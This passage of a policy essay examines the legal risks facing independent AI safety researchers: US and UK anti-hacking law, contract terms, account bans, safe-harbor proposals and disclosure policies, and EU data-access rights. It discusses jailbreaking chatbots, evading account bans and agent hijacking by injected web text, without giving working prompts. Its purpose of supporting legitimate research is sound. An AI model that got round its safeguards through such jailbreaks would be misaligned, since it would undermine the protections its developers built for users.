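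Portugal went further in December 2025, exempting security research from punishment under its cybercrime law on strict conditions. Researchers must promptly report what they find to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center, do no more than necessary, and seek no profit beyond their normal pay. They can't use phishing or overload a service, and they have ten days after the flaw is fixed to delete any data they obtained. Someone who finds a data leak in a chatbot could probably meet these conditions. But a jailbreak that works on every model may have no fix, and it's unclear whether it counts as a vulnerability.

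Germany's justice ministry proposed a similar exemption in November 2024, but the government collapsed before parliament could pass it. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty. Earlier, in January 2024, a German court had fined a programmer €3,000 for opening a database with a password he found in a company's software. He had discovered that the database exposed many customers' data.

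### Five cases

Suppose Ines does five things that AI researchers might do. The table shows how each law would probably apply, though no court has ruled on any of these situations for an AI model.

| What Ines does | CFAA | Contract | Section 1201 | Privacy law | UK Computer Misuse Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets forbidden answers from her paid account | Unlikely | Breach, but little damage | Unlikely | Only if answers contain personal data | Unclear, probably low |
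| Opens a new account after a ban | Real risk | Breach | Unlikely with a valid login | Little risk | Real risk |
| Sends 300,000 automated prompts | Low, unless she disrupts the service | Depends on the interface and limits | Unlikely | Only if answers contain personal data | Low, unless she disrupts the service |
| Comes across another user's conversation | Low if accidental; real if she looks for more | Possible breach if she looks for more | Unlikely if accidental | Main risk if she keeps or shares it | Low if accidental; real if she looks for more |
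| Trains a small model on the chatbot's answers | Unlikely | Main risk | Unlikely | Only if answers contain personal data | Unlikely |

Her paid account is the easiest case. She has permission to use the chatbot, so her situation is much like *Van Buren*, and the company would have trouble showing that a few answers in Zulu about poison cost it anything. Outputs that are illegal in themselves, such as sexual images of children, are an important exception. A good research purpose may not protect someone who generates them, even if the company doesn't object.

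Opening a new account after a ban is much riskier. Ines could argue that the company banned an account and not a person, and that *Sandvig* involved fake accounts too. But if the company has sent her a letter telling her to stay away, *Power Ventures* is a strong precedent against her. In Britain, a prosecutor could use the same letter to help show that she knew her access was unauthorized. The Copyright Office's view that new accounts don't violate section 1201 is no defense to either charge, and the office said it wasn't approving the practice.

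Automated testing is safest through the API, which companies sell for use by software. At one prompt a second, 300,000 trials would take about three and a half days, and a paying customer could run them at that speed within many rate limits. A researcher who instead writes a program to operate the chatbot's website may be breaking a rule against scraping. hiQ lost to LinkedIn in court for breaking such a rule. If the researcher spreads the prompts over many free accounts, the company has to pay for the computing. The U.S. Copyright Office said it would have had to consider such costs before granting an exemption.

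Ines could come across another user's data without doing anything wrong. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Someone who sees such a title by accident hasn't intentionally accessed anything. Ines would take on legal risk if she went back to find out how large the leak is. In 2010, Andrew Auernheimer and a collaborator collected about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners from AT&T by sending its website one device number after another. He was sentenced to 41 months in prison under the CFAA. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014, but only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. Ines should stop as soon as she has enough to show that the leak exists, report it, and keep as little of the data as possible. She would then have a good claim to protection under the Justice Department's policy.

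The legal risk of training a small model is almost entirely contractual. OpenAI's terms, for instance, forbid customers to use its outputs to develop models that compete with its own. A small classifier that recognizes dangerous answers in Zulu hardly competes with ChatGPT, but a small chatbot might, particularly if Ines releases it publicly. OpenAI might find it hard to prove lost sales, but it could ask a court to make her delete the model.

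### Reprisals and the chilling effect

The public record of reprisals against AI safety researchers is short: no known lawsuits, no known prosecutions, and at least two documented cases in which companies closed researchers' accounts. Both cases appear in the U.S. Copyright Office's recommendation:

- Midjourney repeatedly banned Reid Southen, an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts to finish the project. Midjourney closed those too and kept his subscription fees.
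- Baidu suspended accounts after researchers repeatedly tried to jailbreak its Ernie chatbot. Partly for this reason, they left Ernie out of their main study and gave it only a smaller test.

The true number of bans is probably higher, since companies don't have to announce them and a researcher may never learn why she lost her account. OpenAI has also made threats. In September 2024, it warned users who tried to get its o1 model to reveal its hidden reasoning. One of them was the manager of Mozilla's AI bug bounty program. In the *New York Times* copyright case, OpenAI accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" ChatGPT to produce evidence, though it didn't sue over this.

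But many researchers have published jailbreaks of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's chatbots without reporting any trouble. Someone like Ines therefore seems very unlikely to lose in court, at least if she doesn't return after a ban or go looking for other people's data.

A lawsuit could still harm Ines even if she would win it. Suppose her project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a lawsuit, and getting the suit dismissed would cost $300,000. The expected cost is only $300, which a university could easily accept. But if Ines were sued, she would owe the full $300,000, because even a winning defendant in the US usually pays her own lawyers. California is a partial exception, since people who defeat certain suits aimed at their speech can recover their fees there. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had to defend itself for eight months before a judge dismissed X's case, and few independent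 researchers have the money or staff to do that.

Some evidence, mostly anecdotal, suggests that researchers hold back. Longpre and colleagues, drawing on informal conversations among people in the field, report that researchers may choose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, share results only with close contacts, or wait until someone else has published similar work without being punished. Klyman and colleagues add that researchers without connections to the companies may be less willing to take the risk. This evidence doesn't measure how much research never happened, and the Copyright Office was right to ask for examples, although researchers rarely write papers about studies they decided not to do.

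For most researchers, losing an account is probably a more realistic worry than a lawsuit. A company can disable an account at almost no expense and without going to court, and the loss can also stop unrelated work that depends on the same model. Better anti-hacking laws wouldn't prevent this. In 2021, Facebook cut off researchers at New York University by disabling their accounts.

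## Safe harbors for good-faith AI research

A company can remove much of this risk by promising in advance not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. Many software companies already promise not to sue people who report security flaws, and most proposals for AI safe harbors adapt those companies' rules.

### Coordinated disclosure in computer security

If someone finds a security hole in a company's software and publishes it immediately, criminals can use it before the company fixes it, but if she tells only the company, the company may never fix it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which she reports the flaw privately and keeps the details to herself for an agreed period, usually 90 days. She can publish after that, which gives the company a reason to fix the flaw quickly.

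A company's vulnerability disclosure policy explains what outsiders may test and how to report what they find. A bug bounty program also pays for these findings. Many policies also contain a legal safe harbor. For example, GitHub, which hosts software code, promises not to sue people or report them to the police for accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty rules.

This system seems to have worked fairly well for ordinary software. Research cited in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that bounties bring in more reports, often for less money than companies spend on internal security work. Bounty hunters still complain about slow replies and arguments over how serious a flaw is. Bounties add money to whatever legal protection a company already offers, so their success doesn't show how much the promise not to sue contributed.

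This system works less well for AI. A programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines, but a blocked jailbreak may work again with slightly different wording. OpenAI has argued that model safety problems don't suit bug bounties because it can't fix them directly, one at a time. Some companies have also been slow to act. When one team reported that a single invisible change to a text could disrupt several commercial language systems, the team got little response, and most providers didn't fix the problem at the time.

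### The 2024 proposal and open letter

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments to people who test released models. Both would cover attempts to produce outputs that a company's usage policy forbids, so a tester could ask a chatbot in Zulu about poison.

Under the legal safe harbor, the company would promise:

- not to sue over the circumvention of technical protections under copyright law
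- to treat the research as authorized under anti-hacking law
- to waive its terms of service as far as the research requires
- to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else sues her

Under the technical safe harbor, it would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts. It would also promise:

- not to restrict research because the results might hurt the company
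- to run an access program with independent and timely review of proposals
- to offer a transparent appeal when it restricts an account
- to reinstate accounts it had penalized for good-faith research

Researchers, in turn, would have to test only the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for the agreed period. They would not be allowed to disrupt the service or harm its users. A researcher who came across someone else's data would have to stop, report it, and delete any copies.

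The most important condition of a safe harbor is that the company can't be the only judge of good faith. A researcher who followed the rules could defend her conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. A company's safe harbor couldn't protect her from prosecutors, so Longpre and colleagues also asked governments for guidance on testing that might produce illegal material.

The technical safe harbor is harder to run, because a company has to decide quickly whether a suspicious account belongs to a researcher. One option is to let universities and nonprofits approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The paper also sketches a procedure that combines registration with appeals:

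1. Before she starts, the researcher files a form with her institution, her account key, the forbidden topics she plans to test and a timeline.
2. If the company's systems flag her account, staff look for the form. If there isn't one, they can suspend her.
3. If there is one, they check whether she belongs to a recognized institution, whether the violations match her plan, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules.
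4. If they are still worried, they can suspend the account and explain why to her institution or supervisor.
5. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who might have 30 days to decide.

The fourth step weakens this protection, since a researcher who has done everything right can still lose her account for a month. But a company could hardly agree to leave a dangerous-looking account open while it waited for an answer.

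Of the seven companies that Longpre and colleagues compared, OpenAI came closest to a full legal safe harbor. It had added "academic model safety research" to its legal safe harbor after reading a draft of the proposal. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks if people reported the results, but made no explicit legal promise. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research and reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process. As far as Longpre and colleagues knew, Midjourney had still suspended more researchers than any other company, so an appeals process isn't enough by itself to protect researchers.

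They published an open letter alongside the paper, calling for the same two protections. In their announcement, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published, they argued that only a small group chosen by the companies had legal permission to test models that millions of people were already using. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which also makes the case for a safe harbor.

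### Reporting flaws to more than one company

The 2024 proposal deals with one researcher and one company, but a single jailbreak can work on models from several developers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by an overlapping group of researchers, therefore proposed three changes. Researchers would use a standard form for flaws and follow common rules of engagement. Companies would accept reports of all kinds of flaws and give the people who send them a legal safe harbor. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

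Some of the same people then built a tool for reporting AI flaws. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that they had little in common. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know which channels existed, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

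With FLARE-AI, a researcher can fill in one form and send it to several developers, government agencies and incident databases, or download the report and send it herself. The form first asks whether the flaw involves sexual images of children and directs people with such cases to the proper authorities, because even keeping or submitting the evidence may be a crime. Using the tool does not itself give researchers any legal protection.

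### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

HackerOne launched its standard statement for AI, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on January 20, 2026. According to HackerOne (2026), companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorized work. The safe harbor covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls.

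This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, and HackerOne lists both the 2025 paper and a related article on safe harbors among the recommendations it followed. Once a company switches the AI safe harbor on, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, which makes the promise a little harder to drop. But HackerOne's announced commitments don't mention account suspensions, which are the more common problem.

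HackerOne named no adopters when it launched its AI safe harbor. Anthropic appears in the announcement as a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't mean it has adopted the safe harbor. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to CyberScoop's questions for *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Companies that adopt the safe harbor get a badge on their HackerOne page, so researchers can check before they start.

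### What the main developers cover in late 2026

Developers now accept more kinds of reports than they did in 2024, but they still treat reports of security flaws much better than reports of bad model behavior. The table shows what their disclosure policies and bounties cover. The entries for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are based on Piao and colleagues' analysis, which ends in August 2025.

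| Developer | Security flaws | Jailbreaks and harmful outputs | Bias and deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Harmful actions by AI agents; most jailbreaks only in private programs | Not listed; possible case by case |
| Anthropic | Yes | Outside the disclosure policy, but reports are welcome by email | Outside the disclosure policy |
| Google | Yes | Jailbreaks excluded; content problems go to a separate channel | No specific rule reported |
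| Microsoft | Yes | Inputs that reliably cause highly unexpected outputs | No specific rule reported |
| Meta | Yes | Excludes some problems that people can't reproduce consistently | No specific rule reported |
| Amazon | Yes | Excludes problems with no clear effect on security | No specific rule reported |

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, asks people to report jailbreaks but excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from the research it covers. Its safe harbor therefore doesn't protect the testing that produces those reports. Even for security research, the promise not to sue applies only if Anthropic decides, "in our sole determination", that the researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues objected to this condition in 2024. Anthropic has separately expanded its bug bounty to cover attacks on its models' safeguards,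 so some people do have permission to attempt jailbreaks.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers more. For example, it accepts ways to evade an account ban and attacks in which text on a website hijacks someone's AI agent, if the attacks work at least half the time. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI may reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a clear fix. Ines's poison question might qualify if the answer were detailed enough, but she couldn't know that beforehand.

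A company can list what its bounty pays for without promising not to sue or ban researchers. OpenAI's announcement of the safety bounty contains no such promise, and neither does its main disclosure page, which leaves the detailed rules to a separate bounty page. Researchers should check that the 2024 wording on academic safety research still applies before relying on it.

Smaller companies usually offer less. Of the 264 AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, 36% provided no way to report a flaw and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaking, and eight of those excluded it. Skyscanner, a travel site, offers some of the clearest support for bias testing by giving researchers an example query to start from. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the AI incidents in the study, but just 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems.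 The incidents came largely from news reports, which may overstate how common these problems are, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

### Whether a safe harbor would help

The case for a safe harbor has four premises:

1. Outsiders find serious flaws that companies would otherwise miss.
2. Fear of lawsuits and bans stops some of them from looking.
3. A safe harbor would reduce that fear.
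4. People who want to misuse a model would gain little from it.

The first premise is well supported. The researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT and those who discovered emergent misalignment both found things that OpenAI had apparently missed. But they worked without the protections proposed in 2024, so their findings don't show how much more research a safe harbor would produce.

The evidence for the second is thinner. Longpre and colleagues say they know of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but they withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They also admit that their informal sample left out the people whose experience matters most here, those who had been too worried to do safety research at all. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre mentioned researchers' fear that they may hurt their chances of getting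 a job at the companies they test, which no safe harbor can do much about.

The third premise seems likely but untested. A promise not to sue should reassure a university's lawyers, and an appeals process should help someone whose other projects depend on the same account. Neither protection will reassure people who have never heard of it, and the FLARE-AI survey suggests many haven't. A good test would compare how much safety research people did on a company's models before and after it adopted a safe harbor. Piao and colleagues list studies of how policies affect reporting as future work.

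The fourth premise holds up well for the legal safe harbor. A criminal who uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning won't report the jailbreak to the company, so he can't claim the protection. The threat of a suit for breach of contract probably wouldn't deter him anyway.

This argument is weaker for the technical safe harbor, because misusers can pretend to be researchers to get their accounts back. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts a month, 50 of them belong to good-faith researchers, and all 50 say so. If 2% of the other 9,950 users falsely say the same, the company gets about 250 claims, only one in five of them true, so it can't accept them all. Registration helps a lot, because a misuser would have to invent a research project before being caught and find a recognized institution to vouch for it.

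Good faith is also hard to judge in advance. Longpre and colleagues would judge it afterwards, but then a researcher with an unusual project can't be sure when she starts that she is protected. HackerOne tells people to ask about borderline cases first, and to look to common practice in security research if the two sides disagree later. This standard is vague, but it's still better for the researcher than letting the company decide alone. Brundage and colleagues likewise reject blanket immunity and would require researchers to show that they had met specified conditions to be protected.

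A harder objection to answer is that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic reserves the right to change its policy at any time, although the old version still covers flaws that people have already reported. A researcher halfway through a two-year study could therefore lose protection for work she hasn't yet reported. Companies may also neglect their promises. In July 2023, leading developers pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had kept the pledge, and proposed that Congress write a safe harbor for research on generative AI into law. A statute could also bind companies that would never volunteer, which probably include some of those that most need outside testing.

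### Four hard cases

The legal safe harbor proposed in 2024 should protect a hobbyist who finds a jailbreak and reports it under a false name, because it depends on what he did rather than who he is. The technical safe harbor probably wouldn't protect him, because he has filed no form and belongs to no institution. The company could therefore suspend his account, which seems acceptable as long as he can still report the flaw and appeal. A company can't easily give special treatment to someone whom nobody can hold responsible, though a nonprofit could solve the problem by vouching for him.

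An engineer at a rival company tests a chatbot and finds that it gives dangerous medical advice. If she reports the problem and follows the rules, it shouldn't matter who employs her, and under the 2024 proposal the company couldn't object merely because the result is embarrassing. But the waiver covers only her safety research. If she also saves the chatbot's answers to train her employer's model, the company could still sue over that. Her motives are less clear if her employer plans to use the finding in an advertisement. Under HackerOne's definition of good-faith security research, which is nearly the same as the Justice Department's, she would have to use what she learned mainly to promote safety. An advertisement would weaken her claim to good faith, though bounty hunters who work for money also have mixed motives.

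The 2024 proposal protects a researcher who publishes a flaw before the company has fixed it, but only if she reported it and waited the agreed 90 days. Anthropic's rules are less clear because they set no deadline. The company asks researchers to wait for its written notice, although it says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. A fixed period is much better for jailbreaks, since a company may never fix one completely and the researcher could otherwise wait forever. Some programs go further and require researchers to sign nondisclosure agreements. When OpenAI started its first bounty in 2023, Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told Culafi that the program's nondisclosure rule was "shortsighted" and that the public should know about flaws a company chooses not to fix.

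The last researcher wants to know whether a model will explain how to make a dangerous virus. To the company, her test looks like the misuse it most wants to prevent, and a successful test produces the information she is worried about. OpenAI handles such work through its Bio Bug Bounty, now an ongoing private program. It pays up to $50,000 for a jailbreak that gets the model to answer a set of biosafety questions, but researchers have to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2026). Requiring approval in advance is reasonable here, though it would be excessive for Ines's questions in Zulu. The nondisclosure agreement is harder to justify if it covers the fact that the safeguards failed as well as the method and the answers, because she could tell the public that a model failed, and how often, without revealing how to make a virus.

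## Social media platforms and the EU Digital Services Act

Social media researchers have depended on companies' goodwill for longer than AI researchers have, and between 2018 and 2024 they lost much of the access that platforms had voluntarily given them. The European Union responded with Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA), which gives researchers a legal right to access some platform data and will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027.

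### How voluntary access failed

The platforms' best argument for caution came from an academic's misconduct. In 2014, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data about the people who took it and their friends. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, and Facebook later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people. After newspapers reported this in March 2018, Facebook sharply restricted what outsiders could collect. In 2019, it agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for privacy violations.

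Facebook also tried a safer way of working with academics through Social Science One, which Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford announced in April 2018. Independent academics would choose the projects, foundations would pay for them, and Facebook would supply the data, but the results would not need its approval. Facebook did not deliver the main dataset until February 2020. It described about 38 million links that people had shared, with statistical noise added to protect users.

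In September 2021, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that data Facebook had given researchers didn't match a report it had published the month before. The data left out about half of Facebook's US users, those whose political leanings the company hadn't estimated. Facebook apologized and called this a technical error, which it probably was. But researchers had been using the data for a year and a half, and Giglietto found the mistake only because he had a second source to compare it with.

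New York University researchers collected their own data on Facebook's political ads for their Ad Observatory. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political ads they saw. Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, and disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021. It said the extension collected information about people who hadn't consented, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers. Two days after the ban became public, a senior official at the commission told Facebook that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

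Twitter had let academics download up to 10 million tweets a month for free. It ended free research access in 2023, as Boutopoulou recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026). Elon Musk, who had bought the company and later renamed it X, blamed scammers and bots that abused the free service. X later charged $5,000 a month for 1 million posts. At that rate, the old academic allowance would have cost $50,000 a month.

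The following year, Facebook's parent company, Meta, closed CrowdTangle, a tool journalists and researchers had used to see which public posts were spreading. Meta said the replacement, the Meta Content Library, had more complete data, but researchers have to apply for access and commercial news organizations generally don't qualify.

The most ambitious voluntary project studied the 2020 US election. Meta let 17 outside academics design experiments on Facebook and Instagram with its own researchers. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the main papers, the first four of which came out in July 2023. In one experiment, replacing the usual feed with a chronological one for three months didn't noticeably change people's political attitudes.

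Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics often had to rely on them to learn what data existed. Wagner didn't recommend the project as a model. In 2024, another team pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation. The "usual" feed in the experiment therefore differed somewhat from Meta's normal one, which substantially affects how to interpret the result.

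### What Article 40 covers

The DSA's strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These services include Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, as well as shopping and pornography sites. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, children and mental health. The European Commission enforces the rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, as Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026).

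Article 40 gives researchers data for studying these risks, so a good question about something else doesn't qualify. It has separate routes for public and internal data:

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Examples | Public posts and how many people liked them | What individual users saw; results of feature tests; moderation records |
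| Who can apply | Researchers without commercial interests, with or without an institution | Vetted researchers affiliated with a research organization |
| Who decides on the application | The company | A regulator in the country where the company has its EU base |
| Purpose | Understanding systemic risks in the EU | The same, plus assessing what the company does about them |

Ireland's regulator has by far the most work, because so many technology companies have their EU base there. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time. (Coimisiún na Meán is the regulator's Irish name.)

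### One application for internal data

The procedure for internal data comes from a 2025 delegated act that supplements the law. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how it worked for their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities. The team wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had amplified candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tools didn't reliably supply, and for internal records such as reported content and moderation guidelines.

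The researchers applied to the Dutch regulator, known as a Digital Services Coordinator, on October 28, 2025, the day the application website opened. The Dutch coordinator could only give a non-binding opinion. The decision belonged to the Irish coordinator because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland, and the delegated act gave it 80 working days to decide.

In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven things an applicant has to show: affiliation with a research organization, independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding, adequate data security, a need for the particular data and time period, relevance to systemic risk, and a commitment to publish the results for free. On February 19, 2026, it rejected an application for failing to show five of the seven. The applicants couldn't prove that they worked at universities because their documents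 weren't in English or Irish.

Goanta and Iamnitchi admit that some of this was the team's fault. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, when it was a legal request that a company could challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. But much of the official guidance appeared only after the team applied, and two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. If this team failed on five criteria, many researchers with less experience or without a university's lawyers would probably fail too.

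Had the application succeeded, it would have continued as follows:

1. The Irish coordinator sends TikTok a "reasoned request", which specifies the data and how the researchers will get access.
2. TikTok has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that giving access would create serious security weaknesses or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. It also has to propose an alternative.
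3. The coordinator has another 15 days to decide.
4. If TikTok still disagrees, it can ask for mediation. It may also be able to challenge the request through the Irish courts, within tight time limits, according to Mondaq's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.
5. The researchers get the data in a form that suits its sensitivity. For private data, this may be a secure environment, where they can run analyses but take away only results that don't identify anyone. The coordinator can end their access if they break the conditions.

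If everyone used all the time allowed, the first three steps would take nearly five months, before any mediation or lawsuit. That is slow, but TikTok would have to give one of a few specified reasons for objecting, and someone else would decide whether the reason was good enough.

### Results by late 2026

The right to internal data has produced little so far. By May 19, 2026, national coordinators had received 49 applications, mostly about social media, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that no researcher had obtained access yet, though regulators were getting closer after a difficult start. Regulators still hadn't approved any applications by mid-September,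 according to notes in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) on a conference talk by Katrin Weller, an expert on platform data.

The older right to public data has had more effect, mainly because of the case against X. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. A US congressional committee later published the decision as supposed evidence of European censorship. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes its contents. For the first five months after the rule took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees reviewed applications part-time, and they sometimes took more than a month to reply while giving applicants two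 weeks to respond.

The Commission also settled several questions in researchers' favor:

- X can't refuse people because they have no institution or live outside the EU.
- It can't make them pay for access to public data.
- It can't use its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data, which means collecting it automatically from the website.

The third point matters most for independence, because researchers can collect public data without waiting for the company's approval. X could still detect and block a scraper, and the researcher would then have to show that she was eligible.

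In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply, which includes free access and new terms on scraping, although a board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit the changes. Its *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) gives X six months to carry out the plan, so researchers may have to wait until January 2027 for access they should have had in 2023. X is also trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has said it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

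Meta and TikTok may face similar decisions. In October 2025, the Commission reached the preliminary view that both had made it too hard for researchers to get public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable results. Approval rates can be misleading. Bruns reports that TikTok approved about three quarters of applications, while X rejected about three quarters. But Goanta and Iamnitchi describe TikTok's research interface as incomplete and buggy, so approved researchers may still not get the data they need.

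Researchers have also gone to court themselves. In February 2025, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, immediate access to public data before the German election. The court set the order aside in May after X objected. Peers notes that EU case law hasn't yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court, so researchers still depend heavily on the Commission.

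### Whether the Act reaches AI chatbots

The DSA already covers some AI features because they are part of very large services. In October 2025, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch asked for internal data on whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, reduce traffic to other websites. Companies also have to consider AI in their risk assessments. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that Google had added risks related to suicide, self-harm and unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes sexual deepfakes cheaper to produce but mostly discussed images made elsewhere, even though the Commission was investigating sexual deepfakes from X's own chatbot, Grok. Researchers with internal data could check how many of these images came from Grok.

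ChatGPT has its own designation, as a search engine. Its search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. It is unclear how far the designation extends to conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. OpenAI could reply that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging.

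Safety researchers' access to ChatGPT data depends heavily on whether the DSA covers the chat function or only search. Vetted researchers should be able to request data on how ChatGPT chooses, ranks and cites its sources. A psychiatrist who wanted transcripts from users who harmed themselves would have a harder time, because many of those conversations probably never involved a search. If the law covers the chat function, she would have a reasonable argument, because mental well-being is one of the risks the DSA lists. She would still have to satisfy privacy law and show that she needed full transcripts rather than counts.

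The right to public data may also be less useful for ChatGPT than for X, since people's conversations with a chatbot are private. But suppose Ines, the linguist, wants to use a program to send ChatGPT thousands of Zulu prompts. She could argue that answers available to anyone who types a question are publicly accessible, so OpenAI can't forbid her to collect them automatically. OpenAI could reply that the right covers existing data, while ChatGPT generates each answer for her. Nobody has decided this yet. If Ines won, she would have some of the protection of a safe harbor without OpenAI's consent, at least for collecting the answers.

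She would also need to connect her project to the EU, where few people speak Zulu. She might argue that anyone in the EU could translate a dangerous question into Zulu to get around ChatGPT's refusals. The Commission's decision on X helps her, because it allows researchers to look beyond the EU when this improves their understanding of risks inside it.

Article 40 gives researchers access to platform data, but it doesn't give them a way to examine a model's activations, fine-tune it, or test a version without refusals before release. The law never defines "data", so someone could argue that the word includes model weights. But companies already interpret it narrowly, often as ready-made sets of anonymous statistics, according to a summary of Annabell's *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026). OpenAI could also object that its weights are trade secrets, and a coordinator would very likely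 agree.

Researchers will have to wait even for records. If the psychiatrist applied on February 1, 2027, and both the regulator and OpenAI took all the time they are allowed, she would get a decision in late June. OpenAI might have replaced the model by then, but old transcripts would still help explain what had happened to the people who used it.

### Which lessons apply to AI models

Companies can end voluntary access when their owners or priorities change. Twitter gave academics free access for about two years, then ended it under Elon Musk's ownership. OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements with embedded evaluators are less than a year old.

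Researchers also need a way to check the data a company gives them. Giglietto could compare Facebook's dataset with a public report, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same with its estimates of how many users are suicidal. An AI company could let an outsider draw a random sample directly from its records, which would probably reveal an omission as large as Facebook's.

A legal right also needs deadlines, staff and penalties. X obstructed researchers for years under a law that already required it to help them. Lawmakers writing AI rules could usefully copy the delegated act's requirement that a company that objects must choose from a short list of objections and propose an alternative. Under such a rule, OpenAI couldn't narrow Apollo's access simply by interpreting the agreement differently.

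Other parts of the DSA fit AI models poorly. Its obligations depend on how many people use a service, but a model can be dangerous before it has any public users, as OpenAI's internal model was in the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators also often get a week or two to test a model before release, so five months is far too long.

The risks of access also differ between social media platforms and AI models. A researcher who leaks private messages harms the people who wrote them, as Kogan did on a huge scale. Platforms can reduce this risk by removing names or limiting the data. Removing names doesn't make a copy of a model's weights safer, and a thief who got the weights of a dangerous model could use it against people who never had an account.

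## Access rights for regulators and independent experts in AI law

The EU's AI Act, unlike the Digital Services Act, lets the European Commission and the experts it appoints demand access to an AI model itself. Academics can't use this right to pursue their own questions. American states have mostly required AI companies to disclose information about their models, but not to give anyone access to them.

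| Law | Who can demand access | To what | When | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | European Commission | Documents and information | To check compliance | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and its appointed experts | The model, possibly including weights and source code | When documents aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk | Same as Article 91 |
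| California's SB 53 | Nobody; the company publishes its safety framework and a report on each new model | No right to examine a model | On release, and after serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation for not disclosing |
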